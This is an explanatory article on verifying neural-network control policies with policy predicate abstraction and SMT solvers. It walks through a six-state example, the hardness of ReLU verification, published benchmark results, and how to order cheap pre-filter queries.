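# Reducing the cost of SMT and neural-network satisfiability queries when verifying learned controllers

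## What does a verifier ask a solver about a learned policy?

A policy is a function that picks an action in each state of a system, such as how a car should accelerate or which block a robot arm should lift next. Engineers increasingly train neural networks as policies, usually by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network's weights until its actions collect high reward in simulation. The resulting policy, or learned controller, needs only one pass through the network to produce the next action, but people cannot tell from reading the weights what it will do in an untested state. Verification aims to prove mathematically that the policy never takes the system from a permitted starting state into one that its designers regard as unsafe.

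Testing can find failures but cannot rule them out. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) adds that each action changes the state in which the policy makes its next decision, so a policy that looks sound at every step can still end up somewhere unsafe after a long run. The survey separates step-wise verification, which checks whether the network picks a bad action for some input in a given region, from multi-step verification, which covers whole runs. Step-wise tools are more mature. Multi-step proofs take far more computation because they must account for the environment's behaviour as well as the network.

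Policy predicate abstraction (PPA) is a way to prove a multi-step claim by answering many one-step questions. Vinzent and Hoffmann (2021) introduced it in a workshop paper, *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, for systems in which every action has exactly one outcome. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022) extended it to actions with several possible outcomes in a paper of the same title at ICAPS, a conference on automated planning. The work has continued at Saarland University with papers in 2023, 2024 and 2026, and the basic definitions have hardly changed.

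### A six-state system and its policy

A state assigns each of finitely many variables a whole number within that variable's bounded range. In Transport, a delivery problem among the 2022 benchmarks, the variables are the truck's position, its load and the number of packages at each of ten locations. A system with six states, given by a single variable x that ranges from 0 to 5, is enough to show how the method works.

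Operators describe how states change. Each has a label, which names the action; a guard, a linear constraint that must hold before the operator can fire; and an update, which uses linear expressions to compute new values for some variables from the old values. The small system has two operators. The operator labeled "reset" has the guard x ≥ 1 and sets x to 0, and the one labeled "stay" has no guard and changes nothing.

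The policy picks a label, and several operators may share it. Vinzent and colleagues use this to model moves that can fail. In their version of Blocksworld, a planning problem about restacking blocks, every move has a second operator with the same label, under which the move fails and a cost counter goes up. The policy doesn't control which of the two operators is applied, so a proof of safety must cover both.

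The policies in question are feed-forward neural networks. The input layer receives the state variables. Each neuron in a hidden layer forms a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). A hidden neuron is therefore either active, when it passes its sum on unchanged, or inactive, when it outputs 0. The output layer has one neuron per label, without the ReLU, and the policy picks the label with the largest output, a rule known as argmax. The network for the small system has two hidden neurons and two outputs:

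- h1 = ReLU(x − 2)
- h2 = ReLU(2x − 5)
- reset = h1 − h2
- stay = 0.25

On the six states it produces these values:

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| h2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| reset | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| stay | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The policy chooses stay in every whole-number state, but the network would choose reset at some values between them. Up to x = 2, both hidden neurons are inactive and the reset output is 0. From 2 to 2.5, only h1 is active, and the output is x − 2, which rises to 0.5. Beyond 2.5, both neurons are active, and the output is (x − 2) − (2x − 5) = 3 − x, which falls as x increases. The reset output therefore exceeds 0.25 exactly when x lies strictly between 2.25 and 2.75, an interval that contains no whole number.

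A safety property consists of a start condition φ0 and an unsafety condition φU, each a Boolean combination of one or more linear constraints. The policy is unsafe if following it can lead from a state satisfying φ0 to a state satisfying φU. In the small system, a run may start at x = 2 or x = 3, and the only unsafe state is x = 0. A single reset from either starting state would violate the property, but the policy always stays, so it is safe.

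This definition of safety is weak. The example policy meets it by doing nothing, and a policy that gets stuck can meet it too. Vinzent and colleagues let a network pick an action that is impossible in the current state, such as reset at x = 0. The run then stops, so it can no longer reach an unsafe state. Proving that a policy never gets stuck is a separate problem.

With six states, it is enough to evaluate the network at 2 and at 3. Vinzent and colleagues compared this kind of enumeration with PPA on their benchmarks. Enumeration checked each policy for Racetrack, a small driving problem, in under a second, but ran out of its 4 GB of memory on every other problem. The Transport instance has more than 11.7 million start states, and actions with several outcomes multiply the runs from each of them. A proof for such systems has to deal with many states at a time.

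### Constraint solvers

A verifier can reason about many states at once using satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), the problem of deciding whether a logical formula over numbers or other kinds of data has a solution. The tutorial *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Barrett, Tinelli and colleagues, 2025) starts with a puzzle. In 10 years Alice will be twice as old as Bob is now, and in 22 years Bob will be twice as old as Alice is now. A user enters the equations a + 10 = 2b and b + 22 = 2a, and the solver returns "sat", for satisfiable, with the solution that Alice is 18 and Bob is 14. If there were no solution, it would return "unsat". An exercise in the tutorial changes 22 years to 20, which forces b = 13⅓, so the puzzle has a solution in real numbers but not in whole numbers. The reset decision in the small network is a similar problem.

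Solvers of this kind can also prove that a claim follows from some assumptions. The user asserts the assumptions together with the negation of the claim. If the solver returns "unsat", the claim holds in every case where the assumptions hold. Policy verification uses solvers this way. The verifier describes a way in which something could go wrong, and "unsat" is the desired answer.

The SMT language has two other features that matter for neural networks. It has an if-then-else operator, which can express a ReLU directly, and it allows integer and real variables in the same formula. Solvers such as Z3 and cvc5 also accept both in the same sum, which the SMT-LIB standard does not allow. These solvers use exact arithmetic on arbitrarily long numbers, so rounding errors cannot make an answer wrong.

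Vinzent and Hoffmann call a satisfiability question NN-SAT when its constraints include a neural network. The simplest such question is whether any input in a given region makes the network produce a given output. Marzari and colleagues define step-wise verification in this form, as deciding whether some x in a set of inputs X has its output in a set of bad outputs Y. The queries in PPA also describe what the chosen action does to the state.

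### Grouping states by predicates

Before predicate abstraction was applied to neural networks, Graf and Saidi used it in *Construction of Abstract State Graphs with PVS* (1997) to verify communication protocols with a theorem prover. The user supplies a list of predicates, which are true-or-false conditions on the variables, and states that satisfy exactly the same predicates form one abstract state. A program then uses small, separate proofs to work out which abstract states can follow which. For one textbook protocol, Graf and Saidi's tool needed 34 of these proofs, found 5 abstract states and took 68 seconds.

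For the small system the predicates x ≥ 2 and x ≥ 4 suffice. They produce three groups:

- A = {0, 1}, where both predicates are false
- B = {2, 3}, where only x ≥ 2 is true
- C = {4, 5}, where both are true

Two predicates allow four combinations of answers, but the fourth group is empty because no number is both at least 4 and below 2. In general, k predicates give up to 2^k abstract states. For whole numbers, "not x ≥ 4" means x ≤ 3. Vinzent and Hoffmann write negated predicates this way, so B becomes the constraints x ≥ 2 and x ≤ 3.

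The abstraction contains a transition from one abstract state to another if at least one concrete state in the source has a transition to a concrete state in the target. Such a source state is called a witness. Similarly, an abstract state is a starting state if it contains any concrete starting state, and unsafe if it contains any unsafe one. A is therefore unsafe because it contains x = 0, even though x = 1 is safe. The concrete starting states are exactly those in B.

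Ordinary predicate abstraction includes every transition that the operators permit. It would include a transition from B to A, since reset is possible at x = 2 and leads to 0, and an unsafe state would be reachable. That result is correct for the system but doesn't help in judging the policy, which never resets. Policy predicate abstraction keeps an abstract transition only if it has a witness in which the policy picks the operator's label. It drops the transition from B to A because the policy doesn't pick reset at 2 or 3.

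If the abstraction, which groups concrete states into abstract states, has no unsafe path, then the policy is safe in the real system. Vinzent and Hoffmann prove this by contraposition. If the policy is unsafe, some run s0, s1, …, sn begins in a state satisfying φ0, ends in one satisfying φU, and takes at each step an action that the policy picks. Replacing each state with the abstract state that contains it gives a path in the abstraction, because the concrete state at each step witnesses the corresponding abstract transition. This path is unsafe because its first abstract state contains s0 and so satisfies the start condition, and its last contains sn and so satisfies the unsafety condition.

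An unsafe abstraction does not prove that the real system is unsafe, because an abstract path may be spurious, meaning that no run of the real system corresponds to it. For example, if we drop the predicate x ≥ 2 from the example above, the states 0, 1, 2 and 3 fall into one group. That group contains starting states as well as the unsafe state, so the abstraction is unsafe before any transition is taken. Longer spurious paths arise because each abstract transition may have its own witness, so a path can enter a group at one concrete state and leave it from another that no run reaches. Adding predicates can remove spurious paths, and Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann automated the search for these predicates in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2023).

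Some wrong answers from a solver are therefore more serious than others. If the verifier drops an abstract transition that has a witness, it may declare an unsafe policy safe, while keeping one that has no witness causes a false alarm at worst.

### The transition test, constraint by constraint

The transition test decides whether an abstract transition exists. Given a source abstract state, an operator and a target abstract state, it is satisfiable if the source contains a concrete state that meets the guard, that the update maps into the target, and in which the policy picks the operator's label. The technical report by Vinzent and colleagues gives the formula. Unprimed variables stand for the state before the step, and primed variables stand for the values that the update assigns. A variable that the operator leaves unchanged needs no primed copy. Each hidden neuron contributes two real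 variables, one for its weighted sum and one for its value after the ReLU, and each output neuron contributes one.

For the operator reset, with source B and target A, the formula is the conjunction of the constraints in this table. The variables z1 and z2 are the weighted sums of the two hidden neurons, r is the reset output, and t is the stay output.

| Part of the test | Constraints |
|---|---|
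| Ranges | 0 ≤ x ≤ 5 and 0 ≤ x′ ≤ 5, both whole numbers |
| Source predicates (B) | x ≥ 2 and x ≤ 3 |
| Guard | x ≥ 1 |
| Update | x′ = 0 |
| Target predicates (A) | x′ ≤ 1 and x′ ≤ 3 |
| First hidden neuron | z1 = x − 2 and h1 = (if z1 ≥ 0 then z1 else 0) |
| Second hidden neuron | z2 = 2x − 5 and h2 = (if z2 ≥ 0 then z2 else 0) |
| Outputs | r = h1 − h2 and t = 0.25 |
| Winning output | r > t |

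One can solve this query by hand. The source predicates leave only x = 2 and x = 3. In both cases r is 0, which is less than 0.25, so the last constraint fails and the query is unsatisfiable. Without that constraint, x = 2 would satisfy the rest. The proof of safety therefore depends on the part of the formula that describes the network. In larger networks this part makes the query slow to solve, because it adds an if-then-else for every hidden neuron. The largest networks in the 2022 experiments have two hidden layers of 64 neurons each, which gives 128 if-then-elses instead of the two here.

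Vinzent and colleagues illustrate their encoding with two variables, x and y, each from 0 to 5. The only predicate is x ≥ y, and an operator with the guard x ≥ y lowers x by 1. The test is whether this operator can lead from the group of states where the predicate is true to the group where it is false. Without the policy it can, for example from x = y = 1. Every such starting state has x equal to y, with both at least 1, so there are five of them. When a network with outputs n1, n2 and n3 chooses the action, and n2 corresponds to the operator's label, the test gains the constraints n2 > n1 and n2 > n3. It then checks whether the network selects that action in at least one of the five states.

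Because the inequality in the last row is strict, the formula gives a state no transition under any label if two outputs tie for the largest value. A running policy would still pick one of the two actions. The proof therefore covers every state only if ties cannot occur or the encoding resolves them as the running program does. In the small example, ties occur only at x = 2.25 and x = 2.75, so none of the six states is affected.

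Each transition test contains one copy of the network, whatever the length of the runs being verified. Bounded model checking, an established alternative, uses a solver to check directly whether an unsafe run of L steps exists. Its formula contains a copy of the network for every step, and a negative answer rules out unsafe runs only up to the length checked. PPA replaces this growing formula with a great many small ones, and if all of its abstract paths avoid the unsafe states, the guarantee covers runs of any length.

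To write the formula, a verifier needs the network's weights and an exact description of every operator. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) rightly counts both requirements as limits on the method's use, because many learned controllers act in environments for which nobody has such a model. The review also objects that people must supply the predicates by hand, which was true of the 2022 paper, but the automated search of 2023 had already removed that need. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extended the method to operators whose outcomes have known probabilities. Its formula encodes the network as before, with one non-linear constraint for each ReLU, but the target becomes a distribution over several abstract states, which makes each query somewhat longer.

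### Nine questions about one action

With three abstract states, a verifier that builds the complete abstraction must decide nine source-target pairs for reset. The sources differ only in which states they contain, so the answers fit in a short table.

| Source | Pairs to decide for reset | States in the source that meet the guard | Reset output there |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A→A, A→B, A→C | 1 | 0 |
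| B | B→A, B→B, B→C | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |
| C | C→A, C→B, C→C | 4, 5 | −1, −2 |

All nine tests are unsatisfiable because the reset output stays below 0.25 throughout. The stay operator adds nine more pairs, of which only A→A, B→B and C→C are satisfiable. The finished abstraction has three groups, each of which has only a transition to itself. Runs start in B and remain there, and B does not contain x = 0, so the policy is safe.

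Vinzent and colleagues search forward from the abstract start states and expand only the states they reach, rather than building the complete abstraction. In the example, this leaves the three reset pairs and three stay pairs with source B. Safety depends on the pair B→A, because a witness for it would mean that an unsafe group is one step from the start.

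## Why do queries that contain the neural network take most of the time?

The time needed to build an abstraction is the number of queries multiplied by the average time per query. The small system has 18 pairs to decide, or 6 with forward search. In general, k predicates and m operators allow up to m × 2^k × 2^k pairs, so one extra predicate can quadruple the count. Forward search keeps the actual number well below this limit.

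The time per query depends mainly on whether the query contains the network, because every hidden neuron adds an if-then-else.

### One case split per neuron

Apart from its activation functions, a network is just a conjunction of linear constraints, as Kuper, Katz and colleagues observed in *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018), and standard linear-programming algorithms solve those quickly. Each ReLU adds an "or", since the neuron is either active or inactive. A solver can try both cases for every neuron, but n neurons allow up to 2^n combinations, or activation patterns. The small network has two hidden neurons and therefore four patterns:

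| h1 | h2 | Values of x | Reset output | Where reset beats 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | below 2 | 0 | nowhere |
| active | inactive | from 2 to just below 2.5 | x − 2 | above 2.25 |
| active | active | 2.5 and above | 3 − x | below 2.75 |
| inactive | active | none | – | – |

Within a pattern, every constraint is linear. The last pattern is impossible because x cannot be both below 2 and at least 2.5, but a solver that lists patterns still has to check it. Two of the patterns have solutions when x is a real number but none when x must be a whole number. Whole-number variables therefore require a separate search, which can continue after the solver has fixed every neuron.

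The policies that Vinzent and colleagues trained for their 2022 paper have two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons each, for a total of 32, 64 or 128 neurons and up to 2^32, 2^64 or 2^128 patterns. A solver that refuted a million patterns per second would need about 72 minutes to refute 2^32 patterns and more than 580,000 years to refute 2^64.

These figures are upper limits, and the geometry of the network can lower them. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) count the regions of the input space on which a ReLU network is a single linear function. With d inputs and h hidden layers of at most n neurons each, there are at most on the order of n^(hd) regions. For four inputs and two hidden layers of 64 neurons, this comes to 64^8, or 2^48, far below 2^128. But the Transport policy has twelve inputs, for which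 the formula gives 2^144, which is no improvement on 2^128.

### What NP-completeness does and doesn't predict

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a solver for ReLU networks and proves that the satisfiability problem for these networks is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but a fast method for finding solutions would also give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

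The result holds, but the original proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange repaired in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022). Katz and colleagues proposed checking solutions quickly by guessing an input and running the network on it, but gave no reason why the guessed input should have a short description. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which ReLUs are active and solve the linear program that remains. Their argument also shows that, when inputs are real numbers, the problem takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below some fixed limit, so the difficulty comes from the case splits.

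The other half of the proof translates logic puzzles into networks. In the problem 3SAT, one has to choose true or false for each of n variables so that every clause in a list holds, where a clause joins three variables or their negations by "or". Sälzer and Lange turn each variable into a network input x between 0 and 1. Two neurons, ReLU(½ − x) and ReLU(x − ½), add up to ½ only if x is exactly 0 or 1. One further neuron per clause lowers the output if the clause is false. The output can therefore reach n/2 only if every input is a clean true or false and every clause holds, so anyone who can decide whether the network reaches n/2 can solve the puzzle. (The version by Katz and colleagues had a tolerance in place of the exact values 0 and 1, and it let through inputs that were neither true nor false.)

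The resulting network has one hidden layer and one output, so restricting verification to shallow networks doesn't remove the hardness. Restricting it to a small input region doesn't either. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that, for any region of real inputs with positive volume, it is hard to show that a network with one hidden layer stays below a threshold. For networks of fixed depth, Froese and colleagues prove that essentially no algorithm can do better in the worst case than going through the linear regions one by one, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to which 3SAT takes exponential time.

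Adding a little noise to the weights is not guaranteed to make these hard cases easy, so their difficulty does not always depend on carefully chosen weights. Soltanalian (2026) shows this in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* by encoding a logic formula in a network so that satisfiable and badly unsatisfiable formulas give clearly different maximum outputs. The gap between these outputs grows with the length of the formula, and so does the total effect of the noise, but the gap stays larger at a noise level of 2^−11 (about 0.0005, for weights between −1 and 1). An exact verifier that was fast on average after adding noise to any given network would therefore provide a fast randomized method for all NP problems. Soltanalian notes that this does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

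So in theory, every exact solver will be slow on some networks unless a fast method exists for all NP problems. But we can't use this result to predict how long a particular query about a particular policy will take. Katz and colleagues found a wide range when they checked 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs and hence up to 2^300 patterns. For one property about an intruder directly ahead, Reluplex proved it on 42 networks with 23,940 case splits, or 570 per network. For a property about distant, slower intruders, it needed about 1.5 million splits on 41 networks, or some 37,000 each, and ran out of time on four more, although the networks were the same size. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs, the solver could work out the state of all the others from bounds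 on their values.

The general-purpose solvers Z3 and CVC4 solved none of eight simple satisfiable queries, with four hours allowed for each. The optimization solver Gurobi solved three in about a second each and timed out on the other five. Its logs showed that it succeeded exactly when it didn't have to split cases. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. I read the Gurobi result as the clearest sign that case splits make these queries slow.

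Katz and colleagues blame the failure of Z3 and CVC4 on exact arithmetic as well as the lack of direct support for ReLUs.

A network with a higher worst-case bound can be easier to verify. In early experiments, Kuper and colleagues found that networks with many narrow layers were generally easier to verify than networks with a few wide ones, although the formula of Froese and colleagues usually gives the deeper networks a higher bound on the number of linear regions.

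### Wide regions leave more neurons undecided

A solver has to split only on neurons whose state isn't already determined. A neuron is always active if its weighted sum is positive throughout the input region, and always inactive if the sum never rises above 0. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) calls the remaining neurons unstable. U unstable neurons have at most 2^U activation patterns, and according to *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), each neuron that a verifier stabilizes halves the worst-case search.

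In the small network, the range of x determines the ranges of both weighted sums:

| Source group | x | z1 = x − 2 | z2 = 2x − 5 | Undecided neurons | Patterns left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All states, no predicates | 0 to 5 | −2 to 3 | −5 to 5 | 2 | 4 |
| A and B merged | 0 to 3 | −2 to 1 | −5 to 1 | 2 | 4 |
| A | 0 to 1 | −2 to −1 | −5 to −3 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 2 to 3 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 1 | 2 |
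| C | 4 to 5 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 5 | 0 | 1 |

In B the first neuron's sum has a minimum of 0, so the neuron outputs its sum unchanged throughout B and needs no split. Queries from A and C need no splits at all. Without the predicate x ≥ 2, A and B merge into one group, and both neurons become undecided.

A coarse abstraction needs fewer queries, but each covers a wide region in which many neurons could be either active or inactive. Adding a predicate can at most quadruple the number of pairs of abstract states to check. If it settles ten neurons in a typical query, the worst case for that query shrinks by a factor of 1,024. On these worst-case figures, a predicate reduces the total work once it settles more than two neurons per query. Solvers rarely visit every activation pattern, so the actual break-even point may differ.

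### The ICAPS 2022 experiments

Vinzent and colleagues measured how these costs combine on four planning problems, with Blocksworld in two sizes.

| Problem | Start states | Unsafe condition |
|---|---|---|
| Racetrack | 1,000, chosen at random | the car has crashed into a wall |
| Blocksworld, 6 blocks | 202 | all blocks are on the table |
| Blocksworld, 8 blocks | 4,139 | all blocks are on the table |
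| SlidingTiles (8-puzzle) | 4,900 | a certain tile is in a certain position |
| Transport | more than 11.7 million | the truck crosses a bridge with more than one package |

SlidingTiles has failing moves and cost counters like those in Blocksworld. Racetrack has no failing actions, because a car whose actions all fail can always crash. For each problem, the team trained networks of all three sizes with deep Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning. Only some of the Blocksworld and SlidingTiles policies take the cost counters into account. Each run had 12 hours and 4 GB of memory.

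Vinzent and colleagues compared the runtime of PPA with that of ordinary predicate abstraction for each set of predicates. The predicates were chosen by hand, and all had the form "variable v is at least c". The sets grew from a few predicates to enough to distinguish every value of every variable, at which point the abstraction no longer grouped states together.

They name four factors that affect the result. More predicates mean exponentially more abstract states, which increases the number of queries. More predicates also make the abstraction more precise, which removes spurious paths and leaves fewer states to expand. The network makes each query take longer. Finally, a fixed policy with a fixed start condition reaches fewer states than the system could reach under arbitrary actions, which also reduces the number of queries.

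PPA was slower than ordinary abstraction on small predicate sets, most of all in Transport, where it was extremely slow. The policy can only remove transitions, so PPA never expands more abstract states than ordinary abstraction does with the same predicates. The extra time must therefore come from the queries that contain the network. Where PPA takes more than twice as long, those queries account for more than half of its runtime. This is an inference, because the published plots show only total runtimes.

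As the predicate sets grew, the runtime of PPA typically fell to a minimum at medium size and then rose again. In a later paper, Vinzent and colleagues attribute the longer runtimes with small sets to the large input regions of coarse abstractions, and those with large sets to the growing number of abstract states. In Blocksworld, the minimum lay at 40% of the full predicate set in one task and at 56% in the other. At both points, the predicates capture everything except the cost counters, and PPA also proved the policies safe from every abstract start state. The minimum thus depends on which predicates a verifier has as well as on how many. In Racetrack, by contrast, PPA proved nothing safe until the predicates distinguished every state.

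On large predicate sets, verifying the policy could take less time than verifying the system without it. This happened in Racetrack, Blocksworld and SlidingTiles, while in Transport the difference disappeared. PPA can be faster because it may have fewer transitions to check. In the small system, ordinary abstraction starts at B, finds that reset leads to A, and has to expand A too. With two sources, two operators and three targets, it has 12 combinations to check. PPA drops the transition to A, so it expands only B and has 6. At one query per combination, PPA is faster as long as a query with the network takes less than twice as long as one without it.

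Network queries may still take up most of PPA's own runtime in such cases, but they save more work than they add. Vinzent and colleagues caution that this finding depends on their networks being small. With thousands of neurons, the added work could easily exceed the savings.

### Checking whole runs or single states instead

Explicit enumeration avoids solver queries about the network. Vinzent and colleagues' version uses Z3 to list the start states, then runs the policy from each one and follows every possible outcome, skipping states it has already seen. Evaluating the network on a single state takes little compute, but outside Racetrack the method always ran out of memory, even on the Blocksworld task with only 202 start states. Failing moves are the likely reason, since every combination of cost counters is a separate state.

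Bounded model checking has the opposite problem: one formula can describe millions of states, but it gains a copy of the network with every step. This table gives the longest path length that the solver had checked when the 12 hours ran out:

| Problem | 16 neurons per layer | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racetrack | 12 | 11 | 7 |
| 6 Blocks, cost-aware | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 8 Blocks, cost-ignoring | 5 | 5 | 4 |
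| 8-puzzle, cost-ignoring | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 8-puzzle, cost-aware | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Transport | 2 | 1 | 0 |

For 6 Blocks, the last formulas the solver finished contained 192, 320 and 512 ReLUs, compared with 32, 64 and 128 in a single PPA query. A proof up to length 6 gives little assurance about a policy that may run for dozens of steps.

The method found short unsafe runs. In Racetrack, finding a three-step run that ended in a crash took 37 seconds for the smallest network and 317 seconds for the largest. In Transport, a single step was enough to violate the property, so the formula needed only one copy of the network. Finding that step took 57 seconds with 16 neurons per layer and 20,548 seconds, or almost six hours, with 32. With 64 neurons per layer, the solver found nothing in 12 hours. The networks differ in their weights as well as their size, so these times don't establish a growth rate,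 but they show that a query with even one copy of a small network can take hours when it covers millions of start states.

The comparison somewhat favours PPA because its best variants sent their network queries to Marabou, a solver designed for ReLU networks, while bounded model checking used Z3. Some of the difference may therefore come from the solver. Small formulas alone were not enough, since the plainest PPA variant, which used Z3 throughout, finished on only a few predicate sets.

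## Which cheap tests should run first, and when do they pay?

Deleting a constraint from a query can only add solutions, so the weaker query is an over-approximation of the exact one. If the weaker query has no solution, the exact query has none either, and the verifier can drop the transition immediately. If the weaker query has a solution, the exact query may still have none, because the solution found may violate a deleted constraint.

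Both cases occur for the operator reset with source B. For target B, the update x′ = 0 contradicts the target predicate x′ ≥ 2, so the transition is impossible whatever the network computes. For target A, the constraints without the network have the solution x = 2, but the exact query, which includes the network, has no solution because the policy stays at x = 2 rather than resetting.

Tests of this kind remove only transitions that have no witness, though they may leave some of these in the abstraction. A verifier can therefore run any number of them without invalidating the safety proof, so the choice of tests depends only on which ones save time.

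### Four tests cut from the exact query

Vinzent and colleagues derive four such tests by checking parts of the transition test in isolation.

| Test | What it keeps besides the ranges and source predicates | What it omits | What a failure skips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition without the policy | guard, update, target | network | one exact query |
| Label selection | network, winning output | guard, update, target | all targets of all operators with that label |
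| Applicability | guard | update, target, network | all targets of that operator |
| Applicability under the policy | guard, network, winning output | update, target | all targets of that operator |

(The technical report also lists the target predicates among the constraints of the applicability test. This is presumably a slip, since that test has no target.)

The selection test checks whether the policy picks a given label anywhere in the source group. Marzari and colleagues note that off-the-shelf network verifiers can answer such step-wise queries without a model of the environment. In the Blocksworld encoding, the label for a block covers stacking each other block on it, unstacking it from each other block, and picking it up from the table. With six blocks that makes 11 operators, and each has a second version in which the move fails, for 22 in total. If the policy never picks the label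 in a group, the verifier can skip all 22 operators for that group, along with every target of each.

Applicability under the policy can fail even when the selection and applicability tests both pass. Suppose a different policy chose reset only at x = 0. In group A, the selection test would pass because of x = 0 and the applicability test would pass because of x = 1, but no state in A meets both conditions.

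Passing all four tests still doesn't prove that a transition exists. Suppose the small system also has an operator "up" that raises x by 1, and the policy picks it at 2 but not at 3. Without the policy, there is a transition from B to C, since "up" leads from 3 to 4. The policy does pick "up" at 2, which is in B and where "up" is applicable, but that leads to 3, which is still in B. Only the exact query requires a single state in B where "up" is applicable, the policy picks it, and it leads to C.

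### Counting network queries in the small system

For reset, the test without the network rejects six of the nine pairs. Reset always leads to 0, which lies in A, so the test rejects every pair with target B or C. The three pairs with target A pass because each source contains a state that meets the guard. For stay, the same test leaves A→A, B→B and C→C.

The selection test gives a different pattern. It fails for reset in all three groups, which disposes of all nine pairs, and it passes for stay in all three groups, where it achieves nothing. Since it contains the network, it counts as a network query itself. The numbers below are for the complete abstraction, with the variables kept whole:

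| Tests before the exact query | Network queries for reset | Network queries for stay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Transition without the policy | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Label selection | 3 | 3 + 9 | 15 |
| Both | 3 | 3 + 3 | 9 |

Adding the selection test to the test without the policy raises the total from 6 to 9. Half of the selection tests don't fail, and each one that does saves only one exact query here, because the test without the policy would have rejected the remaining targets anyway.

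### Expanding one abstract state

To build the abstraction, the verifier takes an abstract state it has reached and finds all its successors. Vinzent and colleagues set out this step as an algorithm of 23 lines. Several of its tests come in two versions: a relaxed one, in which whole-number variables may take fractional values so that a faster solver can handle the network, and an exact one. For each label, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

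1. It runs the relaxed selection test (line 2) and then the exact one (line 3). If either fails, it moves on to the next label.
2. For each operator with that label, it checks applicability without the network (line 5), then applicability under the policy in the relaxed and the exact version (lines 6 and 7). If any of these fails, it moves on to the next operator.
3. It works out which predicates must be true, or must be false, in every target this operator can reach from the source (line 8).
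4. It calls a search (line 9) that fills in the remaining predicates one at a time, trying "true" and then "false" (lines 17 to 23).
5. Once every predicate has a value, it runs the transition test without the policy (line 12), the relaxed transition test (line 13) and the exact one (line 14). If all three pass, it adds the transition (line 15).

The search in step 4 is necessary because an operator's description doesn't list the abstract states it can lead to. With 20 predicates, there are more than a million combinations of truth values. Line 8 reduces this number by checking, for each predicate separately, whether the source and the operator entail a value. This takes at most two small queries per predicate, or 40 in all, and none of them includes the network.

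For reset from B, the update x′ = 0 makes both x′ ≥ 2 and x′ ≥ 4 false, so A is the only possible target. For stay from B, x′ ≥ 2 must be true and x′ ≥ 4 false, so the only target is B. Therefore, of the six pairs in the forward search from B, only reset to A and stay to B reach the tests in lines 12 to 14. The algorithm no longer needs the test without the policy to reject the other four. With the operator up, x′ would be 3 or 4, so x′ ≥ 2 would always be true but x′ ≥ 4 could be true or false, and the search would try both B and C.

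In larger problems, an action leaves many predicates unchanged. Driving the truck in Transport changes its position but not the number of packages at each location, so the predicates about packages have the same values in the source and the target.

The truth value of one predicate can also determine that of another. If x ≥ 4 is true, so is x ≥ 2, and if x ≥ 2 is false, so is x ≥ 4. The algorithm computes such implications in advance and applies them after every choice (lines 19 and 22). For a variable from 0 to 9 with a predicate at each threshold from 1 to 9, they reduce 512 combinations to 10. But the algorithm records only what a single predicate entails, so it misses, for example, that x ≥ y and y ≥ z together imply x ≥ z. The search may therefore produce a target that contains no states, which the test in line 12 then rejects.

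Every test except the last is optional. In their main experiments, Vinzent and colleagues always used the two tests that leave out the network (lines 5 and 12), on the grounds that these never hurt, and switched off lines 2, 3, 6 and 7.

### The break-even rule

Suppose the exact query takes C seconds on average. A cheap test takes c seconds and rejects a share r of the queries. Running the test first costs c every time, and the exact query follows in the remaining share 1 − r of cases, so the expected time per query is

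c + (1 − r)C.

Suppose a test takes time c, the exact query takes time C, and the test rejects a fraction r of queries, which then skip the exact query. Running the test first takes c + (1 − r)C on average, which is less than C exactly when c < rC. For example, a test that takes a hundredth as long as the exact query saves time if it rejects more than one query in a hundred.

In a hypothetical example, an exact query takes 10 seconds, a first test takes 0.05 seconds and rejects 60% of queries, and a second test takes 1 second and rejects half of the queries that reach it.

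| Tests before the exact query | Expected seconds per query |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Only the 0.05 s test | 0.05 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.05 |
| Only the 1 s test | 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 |
| The 0.05 s test, then the 1 s test | 0.05 + 0.4 × (1 + 0.5 × 10) = 2.45 |
| The 1 s test, then the 0.05 s test | 1 + 0.5 × (0.05 + 0.4 × 10) = 3.025 |

Both tests are worth running, and their order matters. To see which of two neighbouring tests should go first, compare their costs. Test 1 followed by test 2 costs c₁ + (1 − r₁)c₂, and the reverse order costs c₂ + (1 − r₂)c₁. The same queries survive in either case, so everything after the pair costs the same. The first order is cheaper when r₂c₁ < r₁c₂, or

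c₁/r₁ < c₂/r₂.

If the tests are independent, so that each rejects the same share of queries whatever ran before it, running them in rising order of c/r gives the lowest expected running time. Any other order can be turned into this one by swapping neighbouring tests, and none of those swaps increases the expected time. Here the ratios are about 0.083 and 2, so the fast test goes first. The exact query always comes last, whatever its ratio, because no further tests are needed once it has run.

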